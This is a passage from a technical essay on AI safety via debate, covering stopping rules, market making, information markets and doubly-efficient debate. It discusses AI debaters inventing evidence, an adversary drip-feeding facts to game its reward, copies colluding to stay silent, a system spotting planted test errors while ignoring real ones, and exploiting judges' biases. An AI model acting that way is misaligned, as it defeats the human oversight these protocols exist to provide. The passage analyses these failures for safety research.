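### Stopping when there is no limit on turns

With no limit on the number of rounds, r × s is infinite, however small s is. To stop safely, the judge must then know that the total strength of the trailing side's remaining arguments is less than the lead.

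If each argument is at most half as strong as the one before, Ben's next arguments have strengths of at most 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. Together they can never add up to more than 0.4. More generally, if each argument is at most a fraction q as strong as the one before, everything after an argument of strength s adds up to at most

s × q / (1 − q)

| What the judge knows about Ben's remaining arguments | Most he can recover | Can the judge stop at +3.0? |
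|---|---|---|
| Six rounds left, each at most 0.4 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Sixteen rounds left, each at most 0.4 | 6.4 | No |
| No limit, each at most half as strong as the last | 0.4 | Yes |
| No limit, each at most 90% as strong as the last | 3.6 | No |
| No limit, each weaker than the last | No maximum | No |

Even if the strengths of Ben's next arguments shrink towards zero, their total can grow without limit and overturn Ada's lead. With strengths of 0.4/2, 0.4/3, 0.4/4 and so on, this would happen after about 2,760 arguments.

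The judge has to know in advance, from the subject matter or the rules of the debate, how fast the strengths shrink, because a pattern in past turns may not continue.

### Do debaters have a reason to lead with their best arguments?

The optimal strategies in Kovařík and Carey's model determine which arguments the debaters use but not their order, so "strongest first" is an extra assumption. The stopping rule gives the trailing side some reason to present its strongest arguments first.

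Say Ben has one argument of strength 3.5 and several of strength 0.4. The judge is at +3.4, seven rounds remain, and Ada has nothing useful to add. If Ben starts with a weak argument, the judge moves to +3.0, concludes that Ben can recover at most 2.4 in the six rounds left, and stops. Ben loses with a winning argument unused. If he starts with the strong one, the judge moves to −0.1 and Ben takes the lead.

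If Ben always presents his strongest remaining argument, the rule's estimate of what he has left is never too low, so the judge never stops a debate he would have won. He could also safely open with his second-best argument if it was strong enough to keep the judge listening. A debater who is bound to lose might save a strong argument for later to prolong the debate, which wastes the judge's time but doesn't change the winner.

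Early stopping can still change the rewards. Suppose Ada answers 1 and Ben answers 0. Ada's reward is 0.91 if the judge stops at 95%, but only 0.29 if the debate continues and the judge's estimate falls to 65%. Ada therefore wants the judge to stop, while Ben wants to continue even though he can't win. A designer can remove both incentives by giving the winner a fixed reward.

Ben also has to know which of his arguments is strongest. An AI system that finds its best argument halfway through a debate will unintentionally break the ordering, and the judge may already have ruled by then.

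### When strengths don't add up

The stopping rule fails on all three kinds of difficult question because their features are not independent evidence. In the roadworthiness example with even chances, Ada's first three inspection results have strengths of 0.76, 0.85 and 1.10, and the fourth proves her case. Her arguments get stronger, so the strength of one doesn't limit the strength of the next. In the hallway example with evenly balanced switches, the first three switches have no strength and the fourth settles the question. The mileage paperwork is weak evidence until Ben mentions the odometer. Many arguments in ordinary debates are rebuttals like this, and their strength comes from the arguments they answer.

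Evidence can overlap as well. If two car reviewers copied the same test report, the judge should count that report once. A judge who adds 0.4 for each review will overestimate the lead and may stop too soon.

The assumption that claims are truthful matters just as much. Debaters who invent evidence can make it as strong as they like, so the strength of Ben's last honest argument doesn't limit how strong his next lie can be. The threat of a check deters lies about the car's brakes, but not lies that the judge has no way to check. If every argument has a convincing reply, as in the endless chains that Demski and Shah discussed, the arguments never get weaker and the judge can't stop. When a language model scores the arguments, their strengths are only estimates, so stopping is at best probably safe.

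### A judge who ignores selection

The witnesses for Ada and Ben all told the truth, but the judge still ended up with a false picture. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) study the same problem with a judge who averages numbers. Two advocates each hold a large collection of true observations, a fifth of which are 9s and the rest 4s, so the overall average is 5. One advocate wants a high figure and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If they show equal numbers of observations, the judge calculates an average of 6.5.

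Cao and Sun fix this by giving each observation its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds the observation. The first advocate then fills a fifth of their slots and the second fills four fifths, so the judge sees four times as many 4s as 9s and gets the correct average of 5. But somebody has to list all the observations before the advocates choose which to reveal. That may be possible with registered studies or witnesses, but nobody can list every argument an AI system might make.

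A judge could instead allow for selection when interpreting the evidence. If Ben leads with his best argument and its strength is only 0.4, his lack of anything better is a reason to believe Ada. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model leaves this out of the credence, even though the stopping rule depends on Ben choosing his strongest arguments first. Real people probably allow for selection, but not fully. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people trusted selected evidence too much, but these don't show that people ignore selection completely.

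### Knowing in advance how much each feature matters

Kovařík and Carey's other favorable case requires the designer to know beforehand that some features matter much less than others. It does not require independence or any particular order of arguments. The answer can depend on infinitely many features, but changing the first can move it by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on, where L is a number that sets the scale. Such a limit on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz condition.

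The researchers also make each argument smaller. A debater reveals one binary digit of a feature at a time, which halves the range of values it could have. They then state that after N rounds the debate error is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With N = 100 and L = 1, the error is at most 1/1,024, or about a tenth of a percentage point.

One debater can guarantee this accuracy alone. In 91 turns, Ada can reveal thirteen digits of the first feature, twelve of the second, and so on down to one digit of the thirteenth. Each of these thirteen features can then change the answer by at most 1/16,384, and all the later features together by at most 2/16,384. The total is 15/16,384, slightly below 1/1,024, and nothing Ben reveals can increase it. The final step of Kovařík and Carey's proof contains an algebraic error, so the proof doesn't establish the formula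 for some shorter debates, such as those of 9, 16 or 25 rounds. The figure for 100 rounds doesn't depend on that step.

A designer can use such a bound to choose the number of rounds before the debate begins. Kovařík and Carey stress that the halving is only an example, and that other known weights would give other bounds. For a policy question, however, working out how much each consideration could matter may be most of the debate's purpose.

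### Reversing the speaking order

When none of these limits is available, a designer can still look for signs that a debate has failed. In a feature debate, the debater who speaks last is never worse off for going last, because the opponent cannot respond. Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring this last-mover advantage by reversing the speaking order.

Suppose Ada argues for a high estimate and Ben for a low one, and both argue perfectly. The judge ends at 70% when Ada speaks last and at 40% when Ben does. Any answer from 40% to 70% is optimal for either debater, so any answer in that range could win. If the truth is 55%, the winning answer could be wrong by 15 points, and if the truth is anywhere else, it could be wrong by more. In general, the worst possible error is at least half the gap between the judge's final estimates under the two speaking orders. If Ada answers 70% and Ben 40%, whoever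 speaks second gains the full 30 points.

A large gap is therefore a warning, but a small one isn't reassuring. For example, with the 100 witnesses, the judge ends at 50% whoever speaks first. Ada also fails to prove in three rounds that the car is roadworthy, regardless of the speaking order.

Human judges may instead favour the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey thought this possible because early statements can frame the rest of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias such as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points across the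 four biases, although the effect of anchoring alone was not statistically significant. The study can't show whether speaking first helps, because the speaking order never changed within a story.

*When Order Matters* (2026) makes this comparison for language models that answer one another in turn. It reversed the speaking order while keeping the same models, questions and rules, and found a bias towards the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey's calculation doesn't apply to such a gap between the two orders, because it assumes perfect debaters and a judge unaffected by framing. A designer who found a 30-point gap in practice would know that something other than the evidence was influencing the verdict, but not how far the verdict was from the truth.

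## Forecasting the judge's final opinion: market making

Designers rarely know in advance how much each argument could matter. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training one model to forecast what the judge will believe at the end of a debate, while a second model writes arguments that change the forecast. Once the second model can't find an argument that changes the forecast, the forecast should reflect every argument that model could have made, including those it never made.

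The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats market making as a variant of debate. But market making has only one debater, who defends no fixed side and will argue for "yes" on one turn and "no" on the next if that moves the forecast further.

### The two models and their objectives

For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The forecaster, M, reads the question and the arguments so far, together called Qₜ. It forecasts the credence the judge will finally give to "yes": pₜ = M(Qₜ).
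2. The adversary, Adv, writes an argument meant to move that forecast as far as possible: xₜ = Adv(Qₜ, M). It can put questions to the forecaster before it writes.
3. The argument joins the text, which becomes Qₜ₊₁, and the process returns to step 1.
4. When the forecasts stop changing, or after a set number of turns, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a final credence, j.

Each model has a loss on every turn, which training tries to lower:

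M's loss = −j log pₜ − (1 − j) log(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The forecaster's loss is smallest when its forecast equals j. The adversary's reward is the size of the change it causes in the forecast, in either direction. If the question has more than two possible answers, the forecaster gives a probability for every text the judge might write. The adversary's reward is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the old forecast predicts the new one.

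After training, developers discard the adversary and ask the forecaster their questions directly, without holding a debate.

### Five turns about a footbridge

Suppose a village council asks whether a footbridge is safe to reopen, and the forecaster is still early in its training. The figures in this example are invented.

| Turn | Adversary's argument | Forecast afterwards | Change in points | Adversary's reward |
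|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 50% | | |
| 1 | The bridge passed an inspection last year | 80% | +30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | A flood hit it after the inspection | 30% | −50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Divers then found the foundations sound | 75% | +45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | The divers didn't look at the north pier | 55% | −20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | The flood never reached the north pier | 70% | +15 | 0.15 |

The changes add up to +20 percentage points, the final forecast minus the first. The rewards add up to 1.60, because the adversary earns as much for lowering the forecast as for raising it. If the adversary had presented all five facts at once, the forecast would have gone from 50% to 70% and it would have earned 0.20. An adversary maximizing its total reward would therefore give the judge one fact at a time.

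This problem is older than Hubinger's proposal. Katja Grace had suggested getting the truth from a liar by paying them whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because a liar who thinks ahead would split the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger would make the adversary myopic, like the debaters in Demski's scheme. If it cares only about the current turn, it should immediately reveal everything that moves the forecast in its favor. He expected this myopia to be easier to verify than the kind ordinary debate needs, where an inspector has to distinguish a system that plans within one debate from one that plans across many. In market making, any planning beyond the current turn would be a warning sign.

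If the judge ends at 70%, the forecaster's loss is 0.95 for its forecast of 30% and 0.61 for its forecast of 70%, using natural logarithms. With enough training, it should forecast 70% from the start, because it has learned that the flood will come up and that there is a good reply. The large swings come from a forecaster that hasn't yet learned to anticipate such arguments.

Such a forecaster is also the main protection against lies. The adversary loses nothing when a later argument refutes its own, whereas Demski's rule would deduct two points. Hubinger's essay therefore lets each copy of the adversary cross-examine the copy that wrote the previous argument. If the questioning exposes a lie, the forecast returns to its value before the lie, and the copy that exposed it earns a reward. In time, the forecaster should learn that lies get caught and stop changing its forecast in response to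 them.

### When the forecast stops moving

The name "market making" comes from an analogy with a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose a share costs 20 cents and a trader with $100 can influence the event. If she can raise its probability to 40%, she buys 500 shares, which become worth 40 cents each, and doubles her money. If she can lower it to zero, she bets against the event and ends up with $125. If the price stays at 20 cents with such traders in the market, none of them has a profitable way to change the odds.

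In market making, the event being forecast is the judge's final opinion, and traders act by making arguments. The verdict is ready when no available argument is expected to move the forecast. This differs from waiting until the judge feels sure, a rule Irving and colleagues rejected. A judge who feels sure can still hear something that changes their mind, and a forecast can be stable even when it is at 50%.

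A stable forecast may still fail to predict what the judge would think after hearing everything. Hubinger claims only that no *single* further argument would move the forecast much. In the hallway with four evenly balanced switches, revealing one switch leaves the probability at 50%. If each argument can reveal only one switch, a myopic adversary has no reason to make the first argument because it would get no reward for it. The forecast therefore stays at 50%, although four arguments together would settle the question.

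The forecaster may also face questions that take much longer to settle than any it saw in training. A commenter on the essay imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have debated for centuries. If training debates always stop after a fixed number of turns, the forecaster learns to predict the judge's opinion at that point, which may depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology. Hubinger preferred to continue each debate until the forecasts converge. He couldn't say what the forecaster would do with a question whose forecasts converge more slowly than those in training, and guessed that current methods, scaled up, would produce a model that tries to trick people.

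A forecast can be stable and predict the judge perfectly even when the judge is wrong. One commenter worried that the adversary's first message might persuade the judge to adopt an extreme view and ignore all later messages. Another imagined the forecaster telling the judge to run out of the room. Hubinger conceded that false arguments might remain more convincing than true ones even after the judge had heard every counterargument. He thought market making would probably do better than debate because it isn't limited to two sides, but he didn't hold this view strongly.

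### Sums that support each other in a circle

Market making has no opposing debater, which makes long sums harder for a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. A commenter pointed out that this judge has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals, whereas in a debate the opponent could challenge them. The adversary would have to show every addition, so the transcript would grow in proportion to the length of the list of numbers rather than to its logarithm. In complexity terms, market making would handle problems in NP, while debate could reach PSPACE.

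Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the forecaster's own answers to smaller questions, and he changed the procedure to allow this. His judge listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The total of a one-number list is that number.
- The total of a longer list is the sum of the totals the forecaster gives for its two halves.

For the list of eight numbers, the adversary reports the forecaster's sums for the two halves, 33 and 31, and the judge adds them to get 64. Suppose no argument of either kind can change the forecaster's prediction for any list. The forecaster must then be right about one-number lists, since the adversary could otherwise correct it. If it is right about lists of up to four numbers, it must be right about lists of eight for the same reason, and so on. Hubinger thought this reasoning extended to every problem a computer can solve.

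The commenter objected that this judge has to trust answers that are mostly wrong early in training, and that those answers can support each other. The adversary might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the forecaster's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, then justify that claim by citing the forecaster's claim that 8 − 5 = 2. The judge could check these sums itself, but with much longer equations it might see that each claim follows from the other without being able to check either, and the forecast could settle on a false answer.

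Hubinger suggested sometimes training the forecaster directly on the smaller questions. He also thought the judge could, at least in theory, require every claim to rest on smaller ones, but the commenter doubted that people could do this in practice. Another participant expected correct answers to spread from easy cases to harder ones, because the adversary's next copy can earn a reward by pointing out a mistake. In a sum, for example, it could point out that the last number is 12 and the forecaster's answer for the rest is 143, so the total is 155. A judge who knows that the forecaster learns simple cases first should find this more convincing than a roundabout subtraction. But the participant admitted that questions outside mathematics may have no obvious simpler cases.

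Small errors matter too. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a total depends on 100 of its answers, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 are right. Training may then fail to reward the correct total. The commenter thought training might still favor true answers, because a true claim usually has many different arguments for it and they are unlikely to fail in the same way. However, the commenter wanted to see experiments.

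Debate has some protection against circular arguments, because the opponent can point out any that fit in the transcript. Market making lacks this protection, and it also lacks the penalty for going deeper that Barnes hoped would deal with circular arguments too long to fit.

Demski's complaint that an honest judge gives a poor training signal also applies here, and he mentioned Hubinger's proposal when he made it. If subtotals don't change the judge's honest probability, the forecaster learns to ignore them, and the adversary gets no reward for supplying them. Hubinger's judge for sums avoids this by accepting only the two approved kinds of argument. The judge needs this policy in addition to honesty, and somebody would have to invent a similar one for each new subject.

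### An adversary that gains by being unpredictable

The forecasts may also never settle. If for every answer there is an argument that would change the judge's mind, the adversary can always move the forecast. One commenter thought the models might then settle only on a random mixture of strategies, which would give the right answer some of the time.

The adversary can keep earning rewards even when the question has a simple answer. Suppose the question is how many of 100 tossed coins came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, while the judge sees only those the adversary reveals and counts half a head for each of the rest. If the adversary always reveals every coin, a trained forecaster gives the right number immediately and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary reveals a random coin on some turns and stays silent on others, the forecaster can't predict which coins the judge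 will see. Each revealed coin then changes the forecast and earns the adversary another reward.

Hubinger replied that an adversary like this isn't myopic in his sense, because it takes into account how its habits affect the forecaster's earlier predictions. He admitted that training it only on the current turn wouldn't guarantee the right kind of myopia. His critic expected even that training to fail in the coin example.

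### Tests with language models

Few people have followed up the proposal. In 2025 the AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page was still a stub listing three posts. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, which Holmes wrote for a course in 2024, showed that freely available language models can play the two roles, but Holmes hadn't yet implemented the training.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on 16 language models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. They didn't train the models for their roles. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, another copy made an argument meant to change it as much as possible, and the first copy answered again. For the Qwen models, accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. For the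 GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a one-point loss to a five-point gain. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

These gains are measured from a model's first answer to its last, so we can't tell how much came from the arguments and how much from extra chances to think. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to eight points higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate improved the models' initial answers more. Their experiment has no separate judge for the forecaster to predict. They assumed that both copies would act in good faith and left deceptive arguments for later work.

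The stopping rule ends the exchange when the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other, or after ten answers. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56 would meet this test, even though they are still rising and have just crossed the midpoint. Three similar answers are weak evidence of how later arguments would affect the probability.

### Paying for a change once its value is known

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) changes the reward. In one of its examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening. A misleading claim raises the judge's estimate to 40%, and adding the missing context would lower it to 20%. A speaker who is rewarded more for a bigger immediate change will make the claim and leave out the context.

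They instead work out each reward at the end, using everything the judge has heard by then. If the judge's final credence is c, a statement that moves the forecast from p to q earns the following, minus the cost of producing it:

c log(q/p) + (1 − c) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

| Statement | Forecast | Reward for immediate change | Reward valued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claim | 10% to 40% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
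| Missing context | 40% to 20% | 0.20 | +0.09 |

The misleading claim now loses points. Before costs, the rewards add up to the value of moving from the first forecast to the last, so an indirect path between them no longer raises the total. Copies of the model could still gain by agreeing to leave out the context, since the claim would earn 0.31 if no one corrected it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore don't limit the number of speakers, so another copy can always earn the reward for correcting it.

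The exchange ends when the next speaker expects to gain less by adding something than by staying silent. In equilibrium, the first speaker chooses the most valuable statement that nobody can gain by adding to, and everyone else stays silent. The proof works backwards from the end of the exchange, so it doesn't cover chains of corrections that never end. It also assumes a judge who reasons perfectly about evidence.

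Even then, the judge can end up with the wrong answer. Suppose the judge leans towards one option, but another is better and choosing it is worth one point. Making an argument for the better option takes few points, and so does making a reply that refutes it. Refuting that reply would take 100 points. Nobody makes the argument, because defending it would take far more than the one point at stake, so the judge keeps the worse option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge can't lose more points than it takes to defend the right answer, but they haven't yet done so.

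## Checking one disputed step: doubly-efficient debate

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, the right answer loses because defending it takes far more effort than it is worth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates in which defending the truth takes little more effort than working it out. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, released a first version in November 2023.

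One of the paper's examples is an AI model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But developers can't pay a lawyer to read a whole contract each time they train the model on one. They want the lawyer to judge the whole contract after reading only a few sentences.

In the simplest version, both debaters and the judge start with the same written procedure for answering the question.

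1. Ada carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Ben names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, Ada wins, and if it is wrong, Ben wins.

Suppose Ada claims that the eight numbers from the earlier sum make 67, and has to support this with a running total: 7, 19, 24, 33, 47, 50, 61, 67. Ben disputes the seventh figure, 61, so the judge adds 50 and 8 and gets 58. The judge does one addition, instead of the three needed when the debaters searched by halves. A wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step, just as a false total must have a false half.

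### Who has to be efficient

Irving and his co-authors let the honest debater use unlimited computing power in their comparison of debate with PSPACE. The honest debater might then have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real AI model could do.

Under the newer rules, an honest Ada carries out the procedure once, and an honest Ben does the same and compares his results with hers. If the procedure takes T steps, each debater needs time proportional to T log T, where the logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it keeps the work small for both the honest debater and the judge.

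The dishonest debater, by contrast, may have unlimited computing power. Even so, if Ada lies, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Ben can find it by doing the work himself. It follows that in this model lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors had to assume.

The guarantee covers only reasoning that a person could check from start to finish, given enough time. Ada may devise the procedure herself and argue for it, but she has to write it out in steps that people can follow. The guarantee also doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, which the same researchers address in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

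### Why a halt can end the debate

Ada can also reveal her steps one at a time, and Ben can halt the debate after any of them. When he does, the judge checks the disputed step and rules immediately, even if thousands remain.

An early verdict is safe here because the judge is ruling on whether Ada followed the procedure, and nothing she writes later can make 50 and 8 equal 61. Unlike in a feature debate, the judge doesn't need to estimate the strength of the arguments still to come. Ben can't stall, because he gets one halt and loses the debate if the step is right.

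However, a wrong step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since two errors can cancel. The rule makes Ada lose anyway, which is reasonable only if an honest debater almost never makes a mistake. Suppose Ada is honest but gets one step in 10,000 wrong. A transcript of a million steps will contain about 100 errors, and a competent Ben will win every time, even when her answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating the accuracy of AI systems, and leave open whether the debaters might only need to predict human judgment approximately.

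### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about steps such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The researchers therefore treat a human judgment as a random draw, in which the judge picks a person at random and asks them the question. The debate then handles each step as follows:

1. Ada states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of the AI systems so that neither number can depend on the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.85 give 0.47.
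3. If the result is no higher than Ada's probability, the debate continues as if the person had said yes. Otherwise, it continues as if the person had said no.
4. Ben may halt the debate if he thinks Ada's probability is wrong.
5. After a halt, the judge puts the question to many people. If the share who say yes differs from Ada's probability by a set threshold or more, Ben wins. Otherwise, Ada wins.

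If Ben never halts, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The shared draw stops Ada from choosing convenient answers. As long as Ben picks his number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever number Ada picks. She can influence the outcome only through the probability she states, and Ben can challenge that.

The researchers illustrate the method with a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose three studies all found that it does. The procedure asks a random person whether each study is sound, and answers "yes" if at least two are. 80% of people would call the first study sound, but only 20% would say so of each of the other two. An honest run of the procedure would answer "yes" about 30% of the time, so the correct verdict is "no". Ada argues for "yes" and overstates the figure for the second study, which would raise the chance of a "yes" to 77%.

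| Study | Ada's probability | True share | Shared draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.47 | Sound |
| 2 | 90% | 20% | 0.66 | Sound |

If Ada had said 20%, a draw of 0.66 would have marked the second study as flawed. Ben halts at this study. Suppose the judge asks 100 people and sets the threshold at ten percentage points. If 23 of them call the study sound, Ada is off by 67 points and loses, and nobody has to look at the third study. If Ben had let the step pass, Ada would already have had the two sound studies she needed. If he had halted at the first study instead, about 80 people would have agreed with Ada, and he would probably have lost despite being right about the answer.

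### The theorem and its tolerances

The guarantee depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the procedure is to errors in people's answers. Let O stand for the true probabilities of a "yes" to each question, and O′ for any other set of probabilities. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if, for every input,

|P(procedure answers yes, using O) − P(procedure answers yes, using O′)| < K × (largest gap between O and O′ on any question)

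Suppose the procedure answers "yes" more than two thirds of the time when "yes" is correct, and less than one third of the time when it isn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

- the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does;
- the honest debater needs time proportional to at most K² × T log T;
- the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to at most K², however large T is.

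The judge can raise a 60% chance of a correct verdict by repeating the debate. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

The thresholds depend on d, which is 150 × K, rounded up. For K = 1, they are very tight.

| Tolerance | Formula | In percentage points, if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error an honest Ada should stay below | 1/(8d) | 0.08 |
| Gap at which the judge rules against Ada | 1/(4d) | 0.17 |
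| Gap from his own estimate at which an honest Ben halts | 1/(2d) | 0.33 |

Ben waits for a larger gap than the judge does because a wrong halt does so much damage. If Ada's error is below 0.08 points, the judge rules for her at least 98% of the time. Ada can therefore tell small lies and still win, but the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect. If every probability is off by less than 1/d, the chance of a "yes" changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

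To measure such small gaps, the judge has to ask many people. The proof uses 192d² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million when K = 1. A tighter standard inequality would still require about 3.3 million. The number doesn't depend on the procedure's length, but having people carry out every step once would take fewer answers unless the procedure had more than 20 million steps. The judge needs these answers only if Ben halts.

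*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that the protocol is correct, with somewhat different constants. This makes a mistake in the mathematics unlikely, but it can't show that real debaters and judges meet the proof's assumptions.

### Procedures that small errors can overturn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the Lipschitz condition by comparing two statistics about a population. If each person's chance of saying yes is off by 0.1 percentage points, the expected average is off by at most 0.1 points. But when the question is whether an odd number of people say yes, as with the hallway switches, an error about one person can reverse the answer. The researchers think asking for such a statistic is hardly meaningful when nobody can measure the individual answers exactly.

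That seems fair for an odd-or-even count of opinions, but less convincing for a contract, where one bad clause may matter a great deal. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a randomly chosen reader approves each one. It always passes if readers always approve every clause, but only 37% of the time if they approve each clause 99.9% of the time. K is about 1,000 here, and since the number of answers grows with K², the judge would need about 20 trillion answers.

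Asking several people about each clause and taking the majority answer makes the procedure less sensitive. With three readers per clause, K falls to about 35, but the judge still needs about 24 billion answers. The simpler version of the debate handles the contract easily, because it assumes that each clause has a definite right answer and that Ben can point to the bad one.

### What Ben's silence is worth

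People judge disputed steps only during training. Developers later use the debaters without human judges and trust Ada's output as long as Ben doesn't halt.

The more reliably Ben challenges false steps, the more his silence suggests that the answer is right. Suppose half of Ada's transcripts contain a false step that makes the answer wrong, and Ben never halts a correct one. If he catches 90% of the false ones, an unchallenged answer is right 91% of the time. If he catches only 20%, it is right 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% before the debate.

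Ben must be able to find the false step, and he must report it. Zero-sum training is meant to give him both the skill and the incentive, since he wins by exposing Ada's error. But two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, and a system that has learned to collude could stay silent on purpose. Developers could plant false steps to measure how many Ben catches, although a system that recognized the test might report the planted steps and ignore others.

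Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to relying on an opponent at all. They argue that debate requires two properly motivated AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The equal-ability requirement doesn't quite fit doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater with limited computing power can beat an opponent with unlimited power. But each debater must still be able to carry out the procedure and predict human answers, and the theorem guarantees nothing if both are dishonest.

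The paper's alternative uses one AI system and random checks. The system commits to all the human answers its calculation relies on, so it can't change them later. It also uses cryptography to prove that the rest of the calculation follows from those answers. The judge then checks a random sample of them. If more than 1% of a million answers are wrong, for example, a sample of 459 will include a wrong one at least 99% of the time. The method works if the final result would still hold with a small fraction of wrong answers.

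A contract doesn't meet this condition if a single bad clause can ruin it. If one clause in a million were bad, 459 random checks would find it about once in 2,200 attempts, but a competent Ben could point straight to it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method using a single AI system can efficiently check every calculation that relies on outside judgments. An opponent is therefore most useful when errors are rare but decisive, and the judge then depends on that opponent completely.

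### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and five co-authors, measures how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. A question's debate query complexity is the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input or the transcript, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict.

The main bounds treat a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps called gates. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the answer. Logarithms are to base 2.

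| Question or judge | Bits the judge must read |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on all n bits of the input | At least log n |
| The same, but the judge may choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time | At least log n − 3 |
| A circuit with s gates can find the answer | At most log s + 3 |
| A circuit of depth D can find the answer | At most D + 1 |

The lower limit of log n comes from counting the places a judge could look. After reading each bit, the judge can go to one of two places depending on its value, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places across all possible debates. If the judge can never reach some part of the input, a debater can lie about that part without being caught.

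The limit for a circuit with s gates comes from the method used for the hallway of switches, in which the judge reads log s bits to find the gate Ben disputes and three more to check it. The depth limit comes from debaters taking turns to trace a path from the answer back to one input. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read up to 1,001 bits by following the path but only about 23 by checking the disputed gate.

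The researchers then apply the same method to the judge's own work. Ada writes out the calculation the judge would have used to decide the debate, and Ben points to an error in it, so the judge checks only one step. The researchers prove that if a judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length, the questions it can settle are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with some extra information supplied in advance for each input length. For an input of a million bits, they say the judge would read around 20 bits.

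That figure measures bits read, while the 20 million in the noisy version measures answers from people. Reading a bit means looking up whether Ada wrote a 0 or a 1. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes a person's judgment, and estimating how often people would agree takes answers from many people.

The 2026 results also assume a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. If a judge reads 23 bits and misreads each one 1% of the time, the chance of reading them all correctly is 79%, and a single mistake in Ben's directions sends the judge to the wrong gate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open how questions about human values would change the number of bits the judge must read, and whether debates between real language models would need as few as the theory predicts.

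### When most people are wrong

Asking more people reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If 80% of people would overlook a flaw in a study, the judge will get about the same figure from 100 people as from 20 million. An honest Ada has to report 80%, because under the rules she has to predict what people would say. The verdict can then be correct by the theorem's standard and still rest on a flawed study.

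The 2024 paper leaves open whether debate could work when people answer some of the questions incorrectly. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. A debater who is allowed to choose the procedure has many ways to do this, such as proposing a review that depends on statistical flaws few readers would notice. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debaters convey to the judge during the debate.

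## Estimating every subclaim: prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Ada to write out her whole argument. Researchers had hoped she wouldn't need to, because Ben could lead the judge to the flaw in an argument far too large for anyone to write down. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that their experiments with human debaters had undermined this hope, because a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither side can find.

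### Flaws that neither debater can find

One of the paper's examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. Fast tests can tell whether a number is prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number this large. Suppose Ada claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She says that no number in the lower half of the range of possible factors divides it, and that no number in the upper half does. Ben has run a test, so he knows she is wrong about one of the halves, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

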